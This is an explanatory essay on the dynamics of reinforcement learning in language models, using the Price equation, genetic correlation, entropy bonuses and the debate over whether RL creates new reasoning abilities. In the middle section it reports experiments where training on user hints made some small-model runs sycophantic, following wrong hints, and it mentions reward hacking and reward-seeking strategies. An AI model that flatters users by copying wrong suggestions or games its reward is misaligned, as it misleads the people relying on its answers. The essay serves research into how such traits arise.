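Now give every output a score $s(y)$ for some trait. The score might be 1 if the answer contains a bulleted list and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level $T$ is the average score over everything the model might say. If the scores themselves change by $\Delta s(y)$ during the update, the new level is the average of $s+\Delta s$ under the new probabilities, which equals the average of $\omega(s+\Delta s)$ under the old ones. Subtracting the old level leaves

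$$\Delta T=\mathbb{E}[\omega s]-\mathbb{E}[s]+\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

and since $\omega$ averages 1, the first two terms make up a covariance:

$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)+\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

This is the Price equation. The covariance is the selection term, and it is positive when outputs that score high on the trait gain probability. The other part is the transmission term, which covers changes in the outputs' scores. If training covers many prompts, $y$ stands for a prompt and its answer, and the frequencies of the prompts stay fixed.

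Suppose a model's answers fall into four kinds, and an update makes every right answer 10% more likely and every wrong one 10% less likely:

| Kind of answer | Probability before | $\omega$ | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with a list | 0.30 | 1.1 | 0.33 |
| Right, without a list | 0.20 | 1.1 | 0.22 |
| Wrong, with a list | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Wrong, without a list | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

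The share of answers containing lists rises from 50% to 51%. The covariance is $0.30\times1.1+0.20\times0.9-0.50=0.01$, which accounts for the whole rise. The reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so lists become more common because right answers happen to contain them more often.

In biology the transmission term is there because offspring differ from their parents. If the children of very tall parents are on average a little shorter than the parents, a population gains less height than the covariance alone would give. For a trait that one can read off the output, this term is zero. A flattering reply is still the same flattering reply whichever version of the network produced it, so $\Delta s=0$ for every output. (The exception is a trait whose score comes from a judge that changes its standards between the two measurements.)

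Traits inside the network, by contrast, can change even if no output has become more or less likely. The same text may produce more activity along some internal direction in the new network than in the old one. All of that change belongs to the transmission term. It is also hard to interpret, because a fall in activity might mean that the network has stopped using a concept or that it now represents the concept in another direction.

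The derivation holds for any learning rule. If a learner follows the replicator equation, $\omega$ is approximately one plus the step size times the advantage, and the trait level changes at the rate $\operatorname{Cov}(r,s)$, the covariance of trait and reward. If the trait is the reward itself, this rate is the variance of reward, which is Fisher's theorem again.

### Trait hitchhiking

Soubki and colleagues call it *trait hitchhiking* when a trait that the reward does not explicitly target rises or falls because training moves probability between outputs. Their first example is the half-metre tail of the male long-tailed widowbird, which they treat as a sign of fitness that does not cause fitness. The foxes' floppy ears are a better example, because female widowbirds select the tail itself. In the 1982 field experiment that the paper cites, males whose tails a researcher had lengthened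 with glued-on feathers had more success in mating.

Their simplest test uses a policy small enough to check exactly. It has 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, and a separate score for each of the 8,192 combinations. Each combination either has the trait or lacks it, and has a hidden quality that determines how often it earns a reward. The trait does not affect the reward, but the researchers could make it more common among high-quality actions, more common among low-quality ones, or unrelated to quality. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common in the high-quality case and less common in the low-quality case, although the rewards and the course of learning were the same in every case.

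The curve from the Price equation matched the measured one, as it had to, because the covariance equals the change in the trait by definition when every probability is known. A further check is more useful because it tests how many samples the estimate needs when some probabilities are unknown. With at least 64 samples per update, the accumulated error at the end of training was at most 0.0052, and with fewer it reached 0.0244.

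The second test used a real but small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. It had to solve arithmetic problems such as $(36+22)\times6$, each with four answer options. In all conditions but one, the prompts also included a suggestion from a user, such as "My guess is B." The suggestion was right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the condition. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of the suggestion. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates.

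The sycophancy test used 512 new questions, each with two different wrong hints. The score is how often the model picked a given wrong option when the hint pointed to it, minus how often it picked the same option when the hint pointed elsewhere. A model that always copies the hint scores 1, and one that ignores hints scores 0, even if it is bad at arithmetic.

Some models became almost completely sycophantic. When hints were right half the time, one run in three ended up following nearly every wrong hint, and when they were right 75% or 90% of the time, two runs in three did. In the other conditions, the effect of the hint was close to zero at the end of training. The model trained without hints learned the arithmetic, answering 99% of the questions correctly when they came without a hint. The total from the Price equation, averaged over the runs in each condition, differed from the measured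 change by less than 0.016 on a scale where full copying is 1.

It is debatable whether copying the hint is a hitchhiker here. Guessing among four options earns 0.25 on average, while copying a hint that is right 90% of the time earns 0.90. Although the reward function doesn't refer to hints, training in those conditions rewarded the model for following them until it could do the arithmetic well enough to beat the hint. By contrast, a fox's ears had no effect on whether Belyaev chose it. The sycophantic runs look more like the hack in Geodesic's toy model, a second way to earn the reward that can take over if it gets an early lead.

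The third test followed traits inside a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, while it trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. The traits were features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the activity at one layer into thousands of components, with only a few active at once. Before training, the researchers chose 15 of the 32,768 features: the five most positively correlated with correct answers, the five most negatively correlated, and five with a correlation near zero. A completion's score for a feature was that feature's highest activation anywhere in the completion.

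Over 20 updates, the positively correlated features generally became more active and the negatively correlated ones less active, while the controls mostly stayed near their starting levels. Nearly all of the change happened by about the fifth update, though the model kept getting better at the problems after that. Across the three runs, the Price estimate of the change at each update correlated with the measured change at 0.98, with a slope of 1.02. Perfect agreement would give 1 for both.

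These features could not have a transmission term, because the experimenters measured them at layer 12 and trained only the later layers. The same text therefore always produced the same activity at layer 12. This isolates the covariance term, but ordinary training alters all the layers, and Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that freezing layers may be impractical in realistic settings. The experiments leave the transmission term, which is half of the equation, untested.

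Because the identity guarantees the change, the close agreement in both language models is evidence about the estimator, which recovered the change from about a thousand sampled answers per update. The answers were short, at most 56 tokens in the hint task and 256 on GSM8K. The estimate depends on the ratio between two probabilities of a whole answer, and this ratio varies more as answers get longer, so answers with tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning would probably require many more samples.

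### Shared parameters as genetic correlation

Listing the traits that correlate with reward will find the hitchhikers if the learner follows the replicator equation, but under the ordinary policy gradient, a trait that correlates positively with reward can become less common.

In a policy with one score per output, a trait can become less common even when every output that has it is right. For example, suppose one wording of the right answer has no greeting and a probability of 30%. Ten other right answers, which all include a polite greeting, have 3% each, and forty wrong answers, with no greeting, have 1% each. Right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. Under the replicator equation, the total probability of answers with a greeting would rise at a rate of 0.12 per unit of time. Under the ordinary gradient, it falls at a rate of about 0.008, because the common wording's score rises ten times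 as fast as any single polite answer's, and the common wording takes probability from the polite answers as well as from the wrong ones.

In a real network, all outputs share parameters, so reinforcing one polite answer would also make the others more likely. If all ten shared a single score, they would act as one variant with a probability of 30%, and greetings would spread after all. To predict whether a trait will spread, one therefore has to know how much rewarding one output changes the probability of another.

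A short calculation gives the answer. Write $A(z)$ for the advantage of output $z$ and $\eta$ for the learning rate. For a small step along the policy gradient,

$$\ln\omega(y)\approx\eta\sum_z p(z)\,A(z)\,K(y,z)$$

where

$$K(y,z)=\nabla\ln p(y)\cdot\nabla\ln p(z)$$

Here $\nabla\ln p(y)$ is the list of parameter changes that would most increase the log-probability of $y$, and the dot means multiplying two such lists entry by entry and summing the results. If the changes that favour $z$ also favour $y$, $K$ is positive and rewarding $z$ makes $y$ more likely too. If they work against $y$, $K$ is negative and $y$ becomes less likely. If they do neither, $K$ is zero. The probability of every output, including outputs to prompts that never appeared in training, therefore depends on the advantages of all the others.

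Part of this similarity comes from the language model's last layer, where each pair of tokens contributes the product of two factors. One is the similarity of the network's internal states at the two positions. The other compares the network's prediction errors there, where an error is a list with a 1 for the actual token and 0 elsewhere, minus the predicted probabilities. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), a study of models that learn to score answers, shows that the second factor always lies between −2 and 2, so the product depends heavily on the internal states. Two answers therefore affect each other strongly if the network represents their contexts in similar ways, whether or not a reader would think them alike.

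Geneticists know this situation as genetic correlation. Two traits can be correlated because some genes affect both of them (pleiotropy), or because the genes behind them tend to be inherited together. Selection on either trait then moves the other. The formula that breeders use for this carries over to gradient training. Suppose expected reward depends on the parameters only through a list of traits with levels $T_1,T_2,\dots$, and let $\beta_j$ be the amount by which expected reward rises per unit of trait $j$ when the others stay the same. Then

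$$\frac{dT_i}{dt}=\sum_j G_{ij}\,\beta_j,\qquad G_{ij}=\nabla T_i\cdot\nabla T_j$$

In breeding, $G_{ij}$ is the genetic covariance between traits $i$ and $j$, while in a network it is the overlap between the parameter changes that raise them. A trait that has no effect on reward ($\beta_i=0$) still changes if the parameter changes that raise it overlap with those that raise a trait that affects reward.

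Suppose a single parameter governs how often a model sounds confident about both cooking and medicine. Training uses only cooking questions, rewards confident answers, and raises the parameter by 0.5. If the model sounded confident in 20% of its medical answers before training, it now does so in about 29%, although no medical answer was rewarded.

The experiments with hints depended on this mechanism. Neither the 512 test questions nor the wording of their hints appeared in training, so sycophancy could spread to them only through shared parameters. In the small simulation, which had a separate score for each combination of prompt and action, training on one prompt had no effect on any other. The trait could spread there only by being correlated with quality among the actions for each prompt. The Price equation does not distinguish between these two routes, because $\omega$ records what happened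 to each output but not the cause.

In breeding, genetic correlation is a property of a varied population, and a herd of identical animals would not respond to selection. Gradient similarity, by contrast, exists in a single network with a single set of parameters. It changes as the network learns, so two traits that rise together early in training may not do so later.

Nobody yet has a good way to predict these correlations from a description of the traits, though they are partly predictable. megasilverfist (2026), in *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*, reports on a contest to predict them. The organisers trained a model towards and away from each of 24 tendencies and measured the effect on all 24. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, instead of rewards, but training still worked through shared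 parameters. Entrants had to predict the results before seeing them. The best entry's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the measurements, where the highest possible score was about 0.85. If the effects it left blank counted as predictions of no effect, its score fell to 0.28, and an entry based on human psychology came first with 0.30.

In December 2026, Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantitatively describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Van der Weij and colleagues say that arguments about these pressures have so far been mostly qualitative. They want to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address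 the causes of those traits instead of the symptoms, and they report verifying the framework across several training pipelines.

It also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, training on more varied tasks should favour strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Gradient similarity may explain this. In 1,000 updates on a single task, a trick specific to that task and a general strategy can both gain from every update. If the same updates are spread evenly over ten tasks, each task-specific trick gains from only 100, while the general strategy still gains from all 1,000, as long as its gradients on the ten tasks are similar. The argument also applies to good strategies that work across tasks, such as making an honest attempt at whatever the user asked.

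### Frank's general law

The variants so far have been outputs. The Price equation applies equally well to a population of parameter vectors, and the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank has used this to bring natural selection and most of the standard training algorithms under one formula. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes any update as

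$$\Delta\bar\theta=\mathbf{M}\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}+\boldsymbol\xi$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the average parameter vector of the population, $\mathbf f$ is a force, $\mathbf M$ a metric that rescales it, $\mathbf b$ a bias and $\boldsymbol\xi$ random noise.

The force and the metric come from the selection term. With one parameter, the covariance of fitness and parameter equals the parameter's variance times the slope of a regression of fitness on the parameter. With several parameters, the variance becomes a matrix of variances and covariances, $\mathbf M$ (the metric), and the slopes become a list, $\mathbf f$ (the force). Suppose two parameters each have a variance of 0.04 and a covariance of 0.03, and fitness depends on only the first, with a slope of 0.5. Selection raises the first parameter's average by $0.04\times0.5=0.02$ and the second's by $0.03\times0.5=0.015$. The second rises only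 because it covaries with the first, as happened with the foxes' ears. The bias comes from the transmission term, which covers changes in the parameters for reasons other than selection.

Frank gets from a population to a single network by letting the population shrink until all the vectors are nearly the same. The regression slopes then become ordinary gradients. Plain stochastic gradient descent consists almost entirely of a force. Momentum, which keeps an update moving partly in the direction of earlier ones, adds a bias. Adam uses momentum and also rescales each parameter's update using its recent gradients, which adds a metric. Newton's method takes its metric from the exact curvature of the function it is optimising. Frank sees Adam's record of past positions as a population spread out over time.

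This is useful for comparing algorithms because it shows what an optimiser adds to the bare gradient. In a herd, however, the covariance matrix is a property of the animals, and a breeder has to measure it to predict how the herd will respond. In a population of one, every variance is zero, so the engineer has to supply the metric by choosing an optimiser. Frank treats the two cases as mathematically equivalent, which is correct for the size and direction of the step, but they are different processes. Knowing that both have the form $\mathbf{Mf}$ does not help to work out either $\mathbf M$ or $\mathbf f$.

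Frank writes that the law "is not an empirical hypothesis". He calls it a notation for splitting change into parts, and says it is valuable because it unifies different fields.

### Accounting and forecasting

That concession raises the main objection to this approach. The Price equation is an identity, so no observation could count against it. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026), a formal study of selection-like processes, calls the equation "an accounting correspondence, not an independent evolution law".

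The objection is correct. Computing $\omega$ requires the updated model, and anyone who has that model can measure the trait directly. Soubki and colleagues agree that their equation accounts for changes but does not forecast them. In their hint experiment, when hints were right half the time, one run became sycophantic and two did not. The equation tracked all three closely, but it could not be used to predict which would become sycophantic.

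The selection term also includes changes that happen by luck. For a trait read off the output, the transmission term is zero, so the selection terms summed over a run equal the total change in the trait. Soubki and colleagues define a hitchhiker as an untargeted trait for which this sum is not zero. An untargeted trait read off the output is therefore a hitchhiker if it has changed at all over the run, even by luck.

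Luck can move traits in one direction on average, too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) analyses training in which a coin toss decides each reward. Swapping all the ones and zeros in a group gives an equally likely set of rewards and reverses every advantage, so the average gradient is zero. Average behaviour can still change. Suppose an option has a probability of 10% against one alternative, and a random update raises or lowers its score, relative to the alternative's, by 1 with equal chance. Its probability rises to about 23% or falls to about 4%, for an average of 13.6%. An untargeted trait could therefore become more common on average under coin-toss rewards, whereas in the standard model of genetic drift, chance changes a neutral variant's frequency but not its expected frequency. In the Price equation, all of the trait's rise would count as selection.

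Forecasting with the Price equation requires further assumptions, first of all a rule that gives $\omega$ from quantities measurable before the update. Theory supplies such rules for idealised learners, but a real optimiser may not follow them. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested a theoretical prediction about entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its choices. The theory predicts that the change in entropy at each step depends on the covariance between the log-probabilities of tokens and their advantages. In training runs, the rank correlations between the predicted and observed changes were generally small. The study suggests that the theory assumes a different optimiser from the one in use. The Price equation would have matched these changes exactly with the true $\omega$, so the error arises in deriving $\omega$ from advantages.

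Even with the right rule, one step's covariance is not enough for the next. Under the replicator equation with fixed rewards, a trait changes at the rate $\operatorname{Cov}(r,s)$, and that covariance itself changes at the rate

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(r-J)^2(s-T)\right]$$

where $J$ is the average reward. This quantity changes too, at a rate that depends on yet another average, and the chain never ends. An assumption that cuts it off is known as a closure, and physicists need closures for turbulent fluids for much the same reason. Soubki and colleagues name the lack of one as the obstacle to forecasting. For traits inside the network, a forecast would also need some account of the transmission term.

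The company Reflection AI has tried a simple closure on a large scale. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) divides a model's answers into those that show a behaviour and those that don't, and treats the gap in reward between them as constant. Let $\pi$ be the share of answers with the behaviour, $L=\ln(\pi/(1-\pi))$ its log-odds, and $g$ the gap, in standard deviations of the reward among answers to the same prompt. The forecast is then

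$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the training recipe. The engineers measure $\pi$ and $g$ on a few dozen groups of answers before reinforcement learning starts. They fit the constant once, on one finished run, and use it for all the others.

Reflection AI describes this as a replicator-type equation, but the factor $\pi(1-\pi)$, which holds back rare behaviours, belongs to the ordinary policy gradient, not to the replicator equation proper. The company also predicts that the average reward rises in proportion to the standard deviation of the reward within groups. This is closer to natural selection, because it is the form Fisher's theorem takes when GRPO divides the advantages by that standard deviation.

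The reward forecast did fairly well. Across 318 training runs, the predicted gains in the components of the reward correlated with the actual gains at 0.79. The engineers' baseline, which correlated at 0.46, was the pass@k ceiling alone, roughly the reward the starting model could get if it kept the best of several attempts. Squaring these correlations shows that the forecast explains about 62% of the variation and the baseline about 21%. Training deliberately rewarded these components, so the result provides little evidence about hitchhikers. For unwanted behaviours, Reflection AI reports that the behaviour equation predicted whether a reward function would amplify or suppress them. Its engineers used the predictions to design filters and reward changes to counter templated answers and needless formatting.

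Such a forecast becomes less reliable as the reward gaps measured at the start become outdated. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) studied edits to a reward model, a network that scores answers in place of a human judge. It estimated the reward value of five features of the answers, including headers, at the point where the runs with different edits branched off. Changes in the features, weighted by those values, matched the observed ranking of the edits early in training but not late. By the end, the study's forecasts had underestimated the change in the number of headers for two edits that lowered the reward value of headers (the actual change was 2.7 and 2.1 times the forecast) and overestimated it for the edits that raised that value (0.5 to 0.95 times). Breeders face the same limit when selection alters the genetic covariances they measured at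 the start, so they measure them again.

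## Where do new variants come from?

A breeder can select only among the animals in the herd. Similarly, under the replicator equation, an action with zero probability stays at zero. Living populations get new variants from mutation and recombination. The nearest equivalents in reinforcement learning are terms that engineers add to the training objective to keep a policy varied. These terms affect common variants much as mutation does, but they affect rare ones quite differently.

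### Mutation and the entropy bonus

Suppose that each member of a population turns, at rate $M$, into a variant picked at random from the $n$ possible ones. The replicator equation becomes

$$\frac{dp_a}{dt}=p_a(r_a-J)+M\left(\frac1n-p_a\right)$$

In the simplest form of mutation-selection dynamics, mutation raises the share of every variant below $1/n$ and lowers the share of every variant above it.

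Reinforcement learners more often get their variety from an *entropy bonus*. The learner maximises its average reward plus $\lambda H$, where $H=-\sum_b p_b\ln p_b$ is the policy's entropy, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. Under the natural policy gradient, this has the same effect as adding $-\lambda\ln p_a$ to each action's reward:

$$\frac{dp_a}{dt}=p_a\left[(r_a-J)-\lambda(\ln p_a+H)\right]$$

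Yuzuru Sato and James Crutchfield derived the same equation from a model of forgetting, which *Stochastic evolution in populations of ideas* (Nicole, Sollich and Galla, 2017) describes. In this model, a learner keeps a running score for each action, and old payoffs gradually fade from that score. Here, $\lambda$ is the rate of forgetting divided by how strongly the learner responds to differences in score.

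The two equations differ most when a variant's probability is zero. Mutation adds to an extinct variant at the rate $M/n$, so the variant comes back. In the entropy equation, the factor $p_a$ multiplies everything on the right, and $p_a\ln p_a$ shrinks to zero along with $p_a$, so an extinct variant stays extinct. A variant with any positive probability can still recover, because $-\lambda\ln p_a$ grows without limit as the variant gets rarer, though only by $2.3\lambda$ for each tenfold drop in probability.

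With two variants, the entropy equation becomes very simple. Subtracting one growth rate from the other gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_a}{p_b}=(r_a-r_b)-\lambda\ln\frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

which settles when the log-odds equal the reward gap divided by $\lambda$. With a gap of 1 and $\lambda=0.2$, the better variant ends up ahead by $e^5$, or about 148 to 1. Under mutation, the worse variant settles at the share $x$ where selection removes it as fast as mutation supplies it. If $g$ is the reward gap, this means $g\,x(1-x)=M(\tfrac12-x)$. A mutation rate of 0.0134 leaves the worse variant at the same share as the entropy bonus when the gap is 1, but not when the gap is larger:

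| Reward gap | Worse variant's share, entropy weight 0.2 | Worse variant's share, mutation rate 0.0134 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 0.0000002% | 0.17% |

Doubling the gap roughly squares the worse variant's share under the entropy bonus and halves it under mutation. Mutation keeps supplying bad variants however bad they are, and lowers average reward by about $M/2$ in every row, because the worse variant's share shrinks in proportion as the gap grows. In 1937, J. B. S. Haldane found the same rule for harmful mutations. When the gap is large, the entropy bonus lowers average reward very little, but the worse variant has almost disappeared.

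That matters if conditions change. Suppose the worse variant has fallen to one in a million and the gap then shrinks to 1. Mutation brings the variant halfway to its new level of 0.7% in about 0.7 units of time, while the entropy bonus takes about 13. The bonus is far weaker under the ordinary policy gradient, which scales everything, including the bonus, by the action's probability, so the variant would need about 150,000 units of time to double.

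The penalty for drifting from a reference model, which GRPO often includes, works in a similar way. The reference is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and the penalty is a weight $\beta$ times the KL divergence from it. If $q_a$ is the reference probability of action $a$, the term $-\lambda\ln p_a$ becomes $-\beta\ln(p_a/q_a)$, and the policy settles at

$$p_a\propto q_a\,e^{r_a/\beta}$$

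When the reference probabilities are equal, the penalty is equivalent to the entropy bonus. Otherwise it pulls the policy back towards the reference policy, much as immigrants from an ancestral population would, except that it cannot restore a variant whose probability is exactly zero. The penalty also limits how far a variant can spread. With $\beta=0.2$ and a reward gap of 1, the odds of the better of two actions can rise by a factor of at most 148. Its probability can therefore rise from 1% under the reference policy to 60%, but from one in a million to only 0.015%.

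### Extinction in small populations

The equations above describe infinite populations. Nicole and colleagues built a finite version in which a player's mind holds $N$ "ideas", each representing one action, and the player acts on an idea drawn at random. To update the mind, the model draws two ideas and plays both against the same idea from the opponent's mind. One may then replace the other, with a probability that depends on their payoffs. A bonus of $-\lambda\ln(n_i/N)$, where $n_i$ is the number of copies of idea $i$, favours rare ideas. As $N$ grows, the model approaches Sato and Crutchfield's equation.

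When $N$ is finite, though, an idea can lose its last copy, leaving none to receive the bonus. A population with only one idea left is in an *absorbing state*, meaning it never changes again. Mutation would remove these states because it could always reintroduce a lost idea.

Extinction can happen even when the infinite model predicts that two ideas will coexist forever. In games where each idea does better when it is rare, the simulated populations, usually of 200 ideas, settled at a mixture until a large enough random fluctuation eliminated one idea. The time this took grew roughly exponentially with $\lambda$, so a bonus for rare ideas can delay extinction for a very long time. Where one idea always did better than the other, extinction came sooner, and the better idea usually survived.

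A softmax policy never gives a behaviour zero probability, so a behaviour cannot die out completely, as a gene variant does when its last copy is lost. But it can come close to extinction during a training run. If the run samples 50,000 answers, a behaviour with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly never appear, so rewards cannot reinforce it directly. Its probability can then rise only if updates to other answers happen to increase it through shared parameters.

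True mutation is easy to add to a learning rule. *Mutation-Bias Learning in Games* (Bauer, Alonso and colleagues, 2024) modifies Cross's rule by pulling each probability slightly towards a fixed positive value, and proves that, as the step size shrinks, the learner follows the replicator equation with mutation. The change matters in games such as rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium is to play every move equally often. Under pure selection, two learners circle this equilibrium without approaching it. The random steps of Cross's rule push them outwards until they almost never play some moves, whereas mutation pushes them back towards the equilibrium.

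Bauer and colleagues tested the rule on versions of the game with three, five and nine moves, and it came close to the equilibrium in all of them. The two established algorithms they compared it with, and a more elaborate variant of their own, all succeeded with three moves, but none did so reliably with nine. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might have fixed this. The simple rule was slower in the easy games, and it always settles slightly away from the true equilibrium because mutation never stops. A lower mutation rate brings it closer but takes longer. In a three-player matching game, where mutation is too weak to stabilise the equilibrium, all four algorithms cycled without settling.

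### Stored patterns and new ones

Adding back an action from a fixed list introduces only modest novelty. Biological mutation can also produce variants that have never existed before. Whether learning can do this depends on what the learner stores and copies.

*Breeding novel solutions in the brain* (Szilágyi, Zachar and colleagues, 2017) separated the two processes in simulations of 20 *attractor networks*, each with 200 neurons. An attractor network is a group of connected model neurons that stores patterns of activity and responds to an input by settling on a stored pattern, usually one similar to the input. A pattern's fitness was the proportion of neurons that matched a target.

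In the selection experiment, each network first memorised one of 20 patterns, which ranged in steps from the worst possible to the target, along with some random patterns. The networks then learned nothing more. In each generation, the program picked the best output and sent slightly noisy copies of it to all the networks as their next input. If a network produced a better pattern, that pattern became the next input, so the population could reach the target step by step. One of the networks had stored the target from the start, so the search found an existing pattern and did not create a new one.

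In the evolution experiment, the networks initially stored only random patterns. In each generation, some networks then memorised copies of the best output, with copying errors that flipped about 1% of the neurons, and gradually forgot older patterns. Improvements could therefore build on earlier ones, and the population could reach a target that no network had stored. New patterns also came from faulty recall and from blends of several stored patterns, which Szilágyi and colleagues compare to genetic recombination.

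The task was easy for evolution because every neuron that changed to match the target raised the fitness. Rewarding only a perfect match would have left the search without guidance among $2^{200}$ possible patterns. The same problem arises in training language models when a checker gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for everything else.

### Does reinforcement learning give language models new abilities?

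A language model assigns some probability to every string of text, so training cannot create an answer that was strictly impossible before. A more useful test is whether the original model would produce the answer within a realistic number of attempts. Researchers measure this with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is right. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$, so a 1% success rate gives a 92% chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning only amplifies what a model can already do, the original model should match the trained model's *pass@k* when $k$ is large.

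Models whose training data is fully known provide good evidence of amplification. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on a mixture of mathematical texts that included three sets of worked solutions, each in a recognisable format. Two sets used different styles of computer code and one used ordinary prose. They then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K. The models came to produce almost all their answers in one format, usually within a single pass through the problems, and accuracy rose most during the switch.

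The format that came to dominate was usually the most accurate one, but not always. One model began with 62% of its answers in one code format and 28% in a second, and the second came to dominate. The researchers then doubled the amount of the first format in the pretraining data. The new model started with a similar split, and the second format was still more accurate. This time the first came to dominate, and final accuracy was lower. A common variant may have beaten a better one, as in the toy models, but no one could have predicted the different outcomes from the starting shares and accuracies alone. Doubling the first format's data probably also changed how easily the network could improve within each format.

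Zhao and colleagues also gave the penalty for leaving the reference policy ten times as much weight. Some prose answers then survived, as expected from the penalty's equation. Accuracy on a single attempt hardly changed, and pass@64 stayed stable instead of falling.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that this kind of training only amplifies what the original model can already do. It compares models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. During one training run, success on the first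 attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Most of the hardest problems that the base models solved had at least one answer with valid reasoning, and guessing is hardly possible in programming, where an answer must pass tests. The loss of entropy during training explains only part of the result, since making the trained models' outputs as random as the base models' did not close the gap. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions stayed ahead of its base model at every $k$.

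Yue and colleagues also concluded that the base models already contain all the reasoning paths of the trained ones. The evidence for this is weaker. It includes a test of perplexity, which measures how improbable a text's tokens are, on average, under a model. The trained model's answers to two competition problems had low perplexity under the base model. But a few decisive steps can be very improbable without raising the average much. Suppose a 500-token answer contains five choices to which the base model gives a probability of one in a thousand each. These raise the answer's perplexity by only about 7%, yet the base model would make all five choices once in $10^{15}$ attempts.

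The results also depend on the training method. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that standard training gets no signal from the problems that most need new reasoning, because every answer to them fails. Training that gets no signal from unsolved problems will tend to improve what the model can already do, even if it could in principle do more.

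Partial credit is one way around this. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) studied programming tasks that a model had never solved in many attempts. Rewarding the model only for passing all the tests failed, as expected. The researchers then started with a reward for the share of tests passed and switched to the all-or-nothing reward once the model had made some progress. The model still solved under 1% of the tasks for about 450 further updates, before its success rate climbed to nearly 100%. Similarly, a complex organ can evolve if each intermediate form already helps a little.

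Longer training may also help. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that training first concentrates on answers that already work, which can narrow a model's abilities, and later begins to explore, which widens them. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as those from an answer checker.) The 2026 forum post *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR* argues that the method changes a model's tendencies more than its underlying abilities. Commenters on the post cite the study *ProRL* as evidence that prolonged training does more than this. One of them blames the conflicting results on runs that were too short or that let the policy lose its variety.

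Another comment cites AlphaZero, which started with no knowledge of how to play well and reached superhuman strength at board games. This shows that reinforcement learning can create abilities that were not there before. But AlphaZero had an advantage that a language model facing a hard problem lacks. It played against itself, so one side usually won even when both were beginners, and there was something to select.

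### New combinations of old skills

Several experiments have looked for recombination, where a model learns to combine skills it already has separately. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) tested tasks in which a model had to connect information in its prompt with facts it had memorised. When the model had already mastered the component skills, the original model did not catch up with the version trained by reinforcement learning, even with 512 attempts. When earlier training had instead taught the combined task directly, the original model caught up at 32 attempts. Reinforcement learning therefore appeared to create a new ability in the first case but only amplify an existing one in the second, depending on what the model had learned before.

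*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, but removed every puzzle that needed a certain pattern of operations, such as dividing two numbers and adding a third. The model learned to use the pattern anyway. Before training, it could already write expressions of that form but very rarely applied them to the right puzzles, even with many attempts, so what it learned was when to use the pattern.

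*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) tested a model on chains of simple functions. After learning from chains of three, the model solved about 5% of chains of four. Another 300 steps of reinforcement learning on chains of three raised this to 42.6%, while the same amount of training on single functions raised it to only 14.8%. Practice at combining functions therefore helped more than practice on single functions. Because the tasks are artificial, researchers can know what a model has seen before, but it is harder to say how much recombination happens in ordinary training.

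### The evidence from 2026

A model's pass@256 can fall even as it learns to solve new problems, if it loses more problems than it gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, while more problems became unsolvable. Some of these changes must be luck, because a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time.

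They explain the losses starting from the formula for pass@k. If a model solves a problem in one of eight training attempts, its success rate is probably high enough that at least one of 256 attempts would almost certainly succeed. More training on that problem can hardly improve pass@256, but it keeps concentrating probability on the most common solutions. In their runs, first-attempt accuracy rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

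Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. This is better evidence than the count of gains and losses, because luck should not favour the trained model. GRPO would have learned nothing from these problems, because subtracting the group average cancels the reward when every attempt fails. Here, each wrong answer earned −1 with no average subtracted, so an update could make failed answers less likely and leave more probability for answers the model had not tried.

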